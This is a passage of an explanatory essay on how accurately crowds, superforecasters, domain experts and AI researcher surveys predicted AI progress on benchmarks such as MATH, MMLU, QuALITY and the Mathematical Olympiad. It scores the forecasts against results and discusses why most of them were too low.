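The estimates add up to 18 points, compared with an actual rise of 19 in the record. They are rough because OpenAI published few details of GPT-4's training. The 8 points for written-out steps are the most doubtful. Steinhardt attributed them to the brief training on the model's own correct solutions, since another team had gained 8 points that way on an easier set of school problems. Lightman and colleagues say they meant this training only to teach the format, not to add skill. If it added little, some other source must have contributed more than the table shows.

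Steinhardt's expected total of 21 points was close, although half the entries in the table were well off. He expected more technical text to help, but the new record-holder had trained on far less of it than Minerva. He also overlooked that larger models are usually trained on more general text. These errors partly cancelled. An itemized forecast can predict a total well despite such errors if they don't all go in the same direction. The 2021 crowd's forecast for the same date was 49 points too low, and no plausible changes to small items would have closed that gap. The later forecasts were better mostly because the forecasters knew about Minerva.

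Steinhardt had expected general progress in language models to matter more for MMLU scores than anything aimed at the test, and GPT-4's result supported this. He had also thought that better step-by-step prompting might contribute, and had given a 20% chance to systems that look up facts in outside documents. OpenAI used neither to get its result. Steinhardt concluded that he had probably underrated what larger models would do by themselves.

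### June 2024 and June 2025

Steinhardt's reviews covered the first two rounds. Apparently no one has publicly scored the 2024 and 2025 rounds, so their results have to be pieced together. Metaculus ran parallel questions that copied the contest's rules. The mathematics question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to be settled two months later, but it was still unsettled in October 2025.

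The gaps for MATH are easy to fill. *AI's bewildering rate of change* (2024), a blog post from 11 July, puts the best systems at over 90%. In March 2025 the page for the companion question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), displayed 91.1 next to the MATH series, without a label to show whether this was a forecast or a result. It was probably the result for June 2024, because OpenAI's o1 had scored about 95% in September 2024 and a record cannot fall, so nobody would still have been forecasting 91.1% for June 2025.

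The record at the end of 2024 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's question, so the record in June 2025, the last date, was at least that high.

There is less evidence on MMLU. The record in June 2024 was at least GPT-4's 86.4%, and leading models were above 90% by January 2025. Metaculus displayed a figure of 94.6 for the MMLU series in March 2025, but this may well have been a forecast.

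| | MATH 2024 | MATH 2025 | MMLU 2024 | MMLU 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 31% | 52% | | |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 83% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| Metaculus, August 2023 | 88.9% | | 90.2% | |
| Result | probably 91.1% | at least 94.8% | at least 86.4% | above 90% |

The 2021 crowd's MATH forecasts were too low by about 60 points for 2024 and at least 43 for 2025. Metaculus's July 2022 forecasts were too low by about 8 points for 2024 and about 7 for 2025. Steinhardt also registered a forecast for 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The result was about 10 points above his median but below his 95th percentile.

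Three years ahead, Metaculus's users were right about the general level of the scores. They forecast 88%, about seven points below the best system's 94.8%. That gap is significant so near the top of the scale, because they expected the best system to miss 12% of the problems, more than twice the 5.2% it missed.

Their MMLU forecasts seem to have been more accurate. The forecast of 88% for 2024 was at most 1.6 points too high, and the forecast of 93% for 2025 was at most 3 points too high or 7 too low. Steinhardt was struck by the 93% forecast when he first saw it, because it implied that a single model would match specialists across a wide range of written exams. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, and the leading models passed that level in time.

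Metaculus users look even better when judged by their final forecasts, but those forecasts shouldn't count, because they were made after the relevant scores came out. On the MMLU record for June 2023, the final median was 86.61%, with half the probability between 85.59% and 87.92%. GPT-4's score of 86.4% had been public since March. On Barnett's MATH question for the end of 2024, the final forecast, made months after o1's result, was 95.05%. By then, the only uncertainty was whether someone would announce a higher score before the deadline.

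### The date of "competency"

Another Metaculus question asked for a date instead of a score. In *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions*, the user isinlor (2020) invited forecasts of when an AI system would reach competency across MMLU's subjects. The question opened on 28 September 2020, three weeks after the benchmark's publication, and ended with an official date of 20 June 2025.

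That date does not match when the record passed a familiar threshold. GPT-4's 86.4% evidently did not qualify in 2023, and leading models were above 90% by January 2025, so the question either required more than a 90% average or was resolved late. Other questions use the word differently. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces a separate Metaculus question, on the first general AI system, which counts a mean accuracy of at least 90% across all MMLU tasks as high competency.

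The predicted date hardly moved in the final months. The crowd's median was 6 August 2025 in February 2025, according to Metaculus, and 28 July in a copy of the page from July. The last median was 18 August, about two months after the official date. That error is small for a question that had been open for nearly five years, but these forecasts were made in its last few months and are little evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the date in 2020.

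The crowd was also far from sure. In February 2025 it gave a one-in-four chance to dates before 21 October 2024, which had already passed, and the same chance to dates after 7 September 2026. Some forecasters may have believed that Metaculus had yet to recognise an existing qualifying result, and others may have left old forecasts in place.

### Disputes near the top of the scale

When the best systems miss only one question in ten or twenty, small differences in the rules can decide whether a forecast was too high or too low. Tool use is the clearest example. A version of GPT-4 that could run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. If that score counted for the 2024 round, the record was already above Metaculus's 2022 median forecast for that round with ten months left.

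Another reader replied to the commenter who objected to that score, pointing out that the text of the Metaculus series did not rule out calculators. The objector cited a ban on calculators announced in early 2022, but that announcement was in a comment under Barnett's question, which is separate from the series. Forecasters on the two questions could have been predicting different things without knowing it.

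People also disagreed about what the test is for. One argument for allowing calculators was that they run on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain a part that works like one. The objector replied that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic, so the line between a model with tools and one without is clear enough to enforce. For a forecasting question, having the rule in the text before people start to predict matters more than who is right.

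Rules about training data are harder to enforce. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excludes any system "specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", but outsiders cannot check this when a laboratory keeps its training data private. On MATH, Lightman and colleagues, whose research was behind the 2023 record, published their 800,000 graded steps, including those from 4,500 of the test problems. A later system trained on these steps could be fairly tested only on the remaining 500 problems. At 95% it would miss just 25 of them, and five more or fewer misses would change its score by a percentage point.

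The record also depends on which models are eligible. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024) named OpenAI as the leader on MMLU but, unlike the contest, counted only publicly available models, so OpenAI may not have held the overall record. Both the Metaculus question and the contest counted only reported scores. Laboratories have less reason to publish another MMLU result when all the leading models are within a few points of each other, so the official record can stop rising while the systems continue to improve.

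Wrong answer keys limit the score itself. If a fraction $e$ of the official answers are wrong, and a system correctly answers a fraction $a$ of the other questions, its score will be about

$$a(1 - e),$$

because a system that knows the true answer loses the mark whenever the key is mistaken. Suppose that 5% of the answers were wrong. A perfect system would then score about 95%, and one with a score of 93% would be getting 98% of the sound questions right. A score of 99% would be a reason for suspicion, since the system would have to reproduce most of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

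## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

While the Hypermind crowd was forecasting the scores for June 2023, superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about the same two tests in a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, was mainly interested in the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Nobody can score such forecasts soon, so the institute added many questions with earlier dates, including several about AI benchmarks. It wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold a particular view of the distant future, and whether people who disagree can persuade each other.

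### Participants, stages and prizes

Sources differ on the size of the two groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's risk estimates, gives a rounded total of 170, split equally between the groups. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably reversed. A reader's comment on another post in the same series, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, cites a sample of 88 for an estimate from the superforecasters alone. A sample that large requires more than 80 superforecasters and is consistent with 89.

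The experts came from all the fields the tournament covered, so few were AI specialists. Five AI specialists answered one question about the arrival of general AI and nine answered another, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements.

The experts were not typical of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

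The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. In the third stage, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. On the benchmark questions, the median submission date was in July for the first forecasts and in October for the final ones.

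The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. It can't wait until 2100 to pay people, so it also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Persuasive written arguments could earn a bonus too. The benchmark questions did not depend on predicting other people's answers, which is a doubtful substitute for predicting the world because a whole group can share the same mistake.

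Participants answered numerical questions by giving the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast distribution. This let them make the distribution as wide or as lopsided as they liked, which Hypermind's interface had prevented in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published the anonymised forecasts in *xpt-lib*, a collection of the tournament's data and code.

### The AI questions

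Participants in the tournament forecast the state-of-the-art scores in 2024 and 2030 on three exam-style benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with four-option questions about passages of several thousand words, which were too long for many language models of the time to take in at once. Its hard subset consists of questions that people usually got wrong when they only had time to skim the passage.

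Forecasting questions about QuALITY often use what they call an SAT-style score, which deducts a third of a mark for every wrong answer. If a system answers every question and gets a fraction $a$ of them right, its score is

$$a - \frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

Blind guessing, which gets a quarter of the questions right, therefore earns zero, and a system that gets 77% right scores about 70%.

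Participants in the tournament also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students from around the world try to solve six problems over two days. They must write full proofs, which judges mark. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe the contest as the recognised world championship of high-school mathematics. Unlike MATH, the Olympiad has new problems each year, so a system tested straight after the contest cannot have seen them in training, and it gives little credit for a correct final answer without a proof.

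Other questions covered the cost of training the largest AI models and the arrival of general AI.

### The results

The institute scored the first questions in 2025. On all three benchmarks, the best language models did much better than the participants had expected, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to these outcomes:

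| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Other forecasting questions show roughly what AI scored, although their rules may differ from the tournament's. Barnett's question resolved with a MATH record of 94.8% at the end of 2024, and the leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by January 2025. At the Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems.

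The tournament's participants were too low on QuALITY in 2022, but a later forecast by the Metaculus crowd was about 11 points too high. The crowd's last forecast on a question by the user elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, was 80.6, and Metaculus resolved the question at 69.7 for the start of 2025. Expectations for language models had risen a great deal between the two forecasts. The official record may also have fallen behind what the newest models could do.

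### What the probabilities measure

"The probability of the outcome" must refer to a range, because a forecaster who spreads probability over every possible score gives almost none to exactly 94.8%. It most naturally means the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, of a gold medal at least as early. The institute does not explain the calculation in its summary, but this reading can be tested against other figures from the tournament.

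In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with those of Metaculus in August 2023. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The Metaculus median was 90.2%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile must have been close to 90%. The superforecasters would then have given a roughly 5% chance to a record of about 90% or higher, which is near the 7.2% that the institute reports.

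The MATH figures do not fit so neatly. The experts' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a record of 94.8% should have had a probability of little more than 5%, and the institute reports 21.4%. If the probability of a higher score falls in a straight line between those two percentiles, 21.4% corresponds to a record of

$$80 + 15 \times \frac{50 - 21.4}{50 - 5} \approx 89.5\%.$$

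The institute may have accepted a lower MATH record than Metaculus because it used a different date or stricter rules. Or it may have calculated a probability for each expert and then averaged them, in which case a few unusually high forecasts would raise the result. If eight experts out of ten say 10% and the other two say 60%, the average is 20%, although the typical expert said 10%.

If the 2.3% Olympiad probability was derived from the participants' percentiles, it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution below the 5th percentile, the lowest they stated. The superforecasters clearly thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely, but the difference between 2% and 4% should not carry much weight.

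If the probabilities are for results at least as high or as early as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's should average 50% over many questions, because results should fall in the upper half of the forecaster's distribution as often as in the lower half. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

These misses were smaller than those of 2021, when the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the Hypermind crowd's 90% intervals. The three benchmark results were inside the superforecasters' 90% intervals, at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of their distributions, but the Olympiad result was outside. All four were inside the experts' intervals.

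Four results on the same side are still informative. One way to combine them is to multiply the four probabilities. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time, and one as small as the experts' about 13% of the time. The questions were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them, so the true figures are higher. Good calibration and some bad luck could explain the experts' record, but they are a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record.

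However, these probabilities are not a proper score. A participant who was certain of a perfect MATH score by 2024 would have received 100% on that question despite being wrong. The probabilities show how far a group underestimated progress, but not which group's distribution was better overall.

### Olympiad forecasts closer to the date

Forecasters made their Olympiad predictions nearly three years before the result. Later forecasters had much more evidence. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, says that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score but that the baseline was already high, citing Google's AlphaProof.

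Metaculus had two questions on when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and both required more than a gold-level result from any laboratory. In early 2025, the median forecast on *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) was April 2026. The median on *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) was December 2025, with a one-in-four chance of a date before the end of June 2025.

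The second forecast looks reasonable. Huang and Yang got gold-level results on the 2025 problems from three leading publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They used careful prompts and a procedure for checking and refining the solutions. Two of those models were already available during the contest, so much of the remaining work was finding out how to use them.

### Did the experts know more, or hear sooner?

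The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were far lower than their final ones. In the initial stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, meaning they gave only a one-in-twenty chance that the record would be higher. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on 30 June 2022, at about the time these forecasts were due.

The superforecasters' final forecasts took Minerva into account. That one published result raised their 95th percentile by at least 34 points, to somewhere between 89% and 95%. This range follows from the Metaculus forecast of August 2023, in which scores had a 50% chance of exceeding 88.9%, a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile of 95%.

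The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt points out that this may only be because they had noticed Minerva in time, while some superforecasters may have run out of time before the initial deadline. People who work on AI would probably hear of such a result within days, but a generalist answering dozens of other questions could easily miss it.

Hearing about Minerva first cannot explain all of the experts' advantage. By October, Minerva's result had been public for more than three months, and at least some participants had learned from it. One cited Steinhardt's report on the first year of the Hypermind contest "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts' final probability for the MATH outcome was still more than twice the superforecasters', and their probabilities for the MMLU and Olympiad outcomes, where Minerva mattered less, were about three and a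 half times as high.

News from inside the laboratories could also have helped forecasters. The Hypermind participant who had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result in advance skipped it in this tournament too. Others may have heard such news and answered anyway. One team wrote in its notes about "rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4", so some of this information had reached the participants generally, in a vague form.

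Another explanation is that the experts expected more progress without having better reasons for it. People who choose to study a technology may tend to be optimistic about how fast it will improve, so they would seem well informed whenever progress is fast. The tournament's climate questions offer a rough test. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

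In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and in climate technology this made them less accurate. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore not be due entirely to greater knowledge, especially as so few of them took part. The climate results are weak evidence for this, because they cover only two questions and the climate experts were different people from the AI experts.

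Steinhardt was more favourable to the experts. In 2022 he had argued that most AI researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd, but the tournament changed his mind. He noted that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than their colleagues, though he thought effort mattered too. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts had to write down numbers and could win a little money. He still ranked them below Metaculus and himself. His median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as theirs, but he thought their 95th percentile was too low.

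AI experts have also remained more accurate than superforecasters for longer than any advantage from Minerva could have lasted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but also underestimated it.

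### Why the groups did not converge

The merged teams gave the experts a chance to share anything they knew about AI that the superforecasters did not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the long-run threats. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

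Some participants blamed the format. They discussed the questions in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. The same person spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and never got to know their dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous. Another wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed. With this many questions, participants can't have given much attention to a benchmark score two years away.

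Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecast worse on at least one AI question. Participants predicted the cost of the most expensive training run, the computation that produces one AI model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. For 2030, both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million.

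The newsletter Planned Obsolescence criticised these figures in 2023 and predicted that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader found in the tournament's tables that the experts had started with much higher forecasts for 2030 and lowered them after the discussions, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by a smaller amount. People who expected spending to grow so slowly had little reason to expect much larger models, which were one of the main sources of higher benchmark scores.

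### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The AI results are a small part of the tournament's record. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament and reports that 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI as well as subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions in total, probably because many of the 172 covered the same thing at several dates.

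Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate on these questions as experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile.

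Individual participants, however, did not outperform two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about rare events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly and steadily. On such questions, forecasters who think hard and adjust the obvious answer often make it less accurate.

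The AI benchmarks were different. When participants submitted their final MATH forecasts, the record was 50.3%, so a forecast of no change would have missed the end-of-2024 record by more than 44 points. The experts' median of 80% was much closer, and extending the trend would have been closer still. MATH scores had been rising by nearly 3 points a month, and a straight line at that pace reaches 100% before the end of 2023. A forecaster who followed the line and stopped at 100% would have been about 5 points too high. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line needed some adjustment, but the participants adjusted it too much.

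The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend. A median improves accuracy because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If five people forecast 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and the result is 72%, they miss by about 12 points on average, but their median misses by 2. If the result is 95%, all five are too low, and the median misses by 25 points, the same as the average miss. On MATH and MMLU, the participants' errors were mostly in the same direction, so they did not cancel.

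Although the two groups tied overall, their accuracy also differed by subject. The experts were closer on four AI questions, which could make little difference to an average over 38, and the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. The AI results therefore deserve more weight than the overall tie in choosing whom to ask about AI scores, though they involve few questions and experts.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

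The institute had hoped that the early results would help settle a disagreement about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which the median AI expert in the tournament put at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. If the more accurate forecasters on near-term questions had mostly been on one side, that would have been some reason to trust that side.

The institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Underestimating AI progress did not change this result, partly because most of the questions used to measure accuracy were not about AI.

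The short-run questions may also have been unable to show which side forecasts more accurately. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. People who make almost the same forecasts for 2025 will get almost the same scores on them, even if they disagree widely about 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

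## Surveys of AI researchers on exam-like milestones

Few AI specialists took part in the tournament, but surveys have reached hundreds or thousands of AI researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. Four of these surveys, in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, a few of which resemble exams.

Katja Grace, a researcher in Berkeley, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 survey reran the earlier two with almost all the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. A different team ran a survey in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

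| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 were usable for forecasts | 20% | 22 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks. In 2023 each task received about 250 forecasts, but in 2019 it was about 37.

The surveyors randomly assigned people to one of two forms of question. Some estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues instead asked when AI would have done the task publicly, which is easier to check, and used shorter periods of 1, 5 and 10 years.

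### The tasks closest to exams

The most exam-like task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, with the example question of how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Another exam-like task was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

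Three tasks involved answering questions. In two of them, AI had to beat an expert with internet access on questions that are easy to look up. Some were simple, such as which substance makes oleander poisonous, and others were open-ended, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave is on. The third was to give good answers to questions with no definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct. Another task, writing clear Python code to sort a list, resembles a student exercise.

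None of the four surveys included a question about bar exams, medical licensing exams or any other professional exam, or about scores on MMLU or MATH. The closest question to a professional exam was when AI could fully replace surgeons, which is much harder than passing a surgeon's exams. The surveys therefore do not directly show whether researchers expected AI to pass professional exams when it did.

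The table gives the median answers of people who were asked for the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being met. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander judged when AI had met each milestone.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 | 2029 (college essay) | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple factual questions | 2021 | not asked | 2026–27 | 2022 |
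| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | not asked | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | not asked | 2032 | 2022 |
| Python sorting program | 2026 | 2029 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2032 | 2027 | not by June 2023 |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so the Putnam milestone has probably been feasible since about then. If so, the 2016 median was about 26 years too late and the 2022 median about two years too late. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave every task in the table at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

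The dates in the "Met" column are judgements, since nobody set these tasks as a fixed test with a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2022 that AI might already be able to write the history essay and answer the simple factual questions, but they knew of nobody who had checked. They counted two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by January 2022, one in poker and one in Atari games, whereas the respondents' forecasts had implied about four. Alexander agreed about poker but listed the Atari milestone as unmet in 2023.

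### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The most thorough scoring of the 2016 survey is Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Levermore used the median answers on all 32 tasks from respondents who were asked to give years. He was writing six and a half years after the survey, but its definition of "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, so he looked at what the experts had expected within five and a half years.

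He then rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the experts had been asked about, with a minimum of 10%. For open-ended factual questions, their medians were a 10% chance after 5 years and 50% after 10, so he counted the forecast as 10%. He judged that AI had met this milestone, which gave a Brier score of $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. He also counted the Putnam forecast as 10%, but AI had not met that milestone, so the score was 0.01.

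Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. The forecasts' average Brier score was initially 0.19. After a reader questioned several verdicts, he reversed two, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft but could explain its moves in games. This raised the score to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score because he had counted that forecast as 50%, which scores the same whether or not the milestone is met.

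The experts' score of 0.21 was better than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% for everything, or the roughly 0.36 from choosing at random between 10%, 50% and 90%. Levermore also calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

A harder comparison is with someone who knew roughly how many milestones AI would meet but not which ones. Ten out of 32 is 31%, and giving every task that probability would score

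$$0.31 \times (1 - 0.31) \approx 0.21,$$

the same as the experts. Nobody could have known the exact number in 2016, but the experts' own expected total of 9 implies an average of 28%, and giving every task that probability would have scored 0.22. They were about right on how much AI would achieve, but their separate forecasts for each task added very little.

Levermore found some sign that the experts could tell easier tasks from harder ones. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was smaller than it looked.

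He thought that rounding the forecasts down had unfairly penalised the experts. It seems to have made little difference, because reading the probabilities off straight lines between the stated points gives a score of about 0.22. The verdicts matter more. Changing one from "not met" to "met" on a forecast of 10% adds

$$\frac{0.81 - 0.01}{32} = 0.025$$

to the average. The history essay is such a case. Levermore counted it as not met by February 2023, partly because a teacher had given two essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. He soon accepted that the AI in Microsoft's Bing search engine could write a good enough essay, but it had come out too late for his deadline. Counting it would have raised the score to 0.24, hardly better than stating 50% for everything.

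The Python task could move the score the other way. In the survey, the system would be "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. One critic objected that language models' training data had included sorting programs. Levermore thought the wording restricted only what the system received when asked to do the task. If the critic was right, the experts' score would improve to 0.19.

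Levermore acknowledged that his verdicts were somewhat subjective, and thought the true number of milestones met could be from 7 to 15. Laboratories might also have met some without announcing it. He wrote the post quickly, with less checking than his organisation usually required. He also warned that accurate forecasts about these tasks might not imply accurate forecasts about the more distant future.

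### Forecasts of things AI could already do

Alexander was also impressed by the 2016 answers at first. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. He changed his mind because of the 2022 survey. Nine of its milestones had been met by June 2023, all sooner than the median respondent expected, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

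AI had met some of the milestones before the 2022 survey. An AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. AI could write a Python sorting program by 2021, but the median respondent expected that in 2025.

People may have found it so odd to be asked about something AI could already do that they assumed they had misunderstood the question. Alexander tested this explanation with ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. He and his fellow judges decided that it met five more milestones, evidently including all three question-answering tasks. No AI had met these milestones when people answered, so these were not trick questions, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years.

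The count of nine early and none late overstates the evidence that the forecasts were too late. The soonest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The eight surprises are better evidence, because if the respondents had been calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving.

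Alexander suspected that respondents might have been choosing a number of years that sounded right for a hard but solvable problem, rather than really forecasting dates, and would choose much the same number whenever they were asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, if respondents had kept to the same date, and six years, if they had always given the same number of years. On this view, the 2016 experts did well partly because their usual number happened to be about right.

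The medians in his tables support this suspicion. In 2016, the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including folding laundry, winning at poker and matching the best Putnam entrants. Some round medians are unsurprising because people like round numbers, but when half the tasks have the same median, the survey is little help in predicting which will come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order.

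The 2022 Putnam forecast therefore deserves only limited credit. It was much more accurate than the tournament superforecasters' Olympiad forecast, but the researchers gave the same five-year forecast for folding laundry.

### How the wording changed the answers

Alexander also complained that the answers depended on how the surveyors asked. In 2016, respondents who were asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into categories said 2020, while those asked for a probability gave 50% for 2026. Two similar questions about when AI would outperform people at everything produced dates 77 years apart.

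The history essay is a more telling example because it was the 2016 survey's most striking successful forecast. The median answer of 2023 came from the 20 people who were asked for a year. Another 22 were asked for probabilities instead, and their median was a 50% chance within 20 years, or by 2036.

The detailed results in Zhang and colleagues make it possible to see what happened when the surveyors offered closer dates:

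| | Years until a 50% chance | Probabilities for the three dates offered |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2016 | 7 | 25% in 10 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| Essay, 2019 | 10 | 5% in 1 year, 50% in 5, 85% in 10 |
| Putnam, 2016 | 35 | 5% in 10 years, 20% in 20, 50% in 50 |
| Putnam, 2019 | 12.5 | 5% in 1 year, 20% in 5, 50% in 10 |

The three median probabilities for the Putnam were the same in both years, although the last date respondents were asked about was 50 years away in 2016 and only 10 in 2019. Respondents may have treated the dates as "soon", "later" and "much later" and chosen probabilities to match. They had also become more optimistic, since the median among those asked for a year fell from 35 years away to 12.5. Zhang and colleagues combined both forms of question and found that the expected date had moved 29 years earlier. Part of that shift may have come from the change in the dates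 used in the question.

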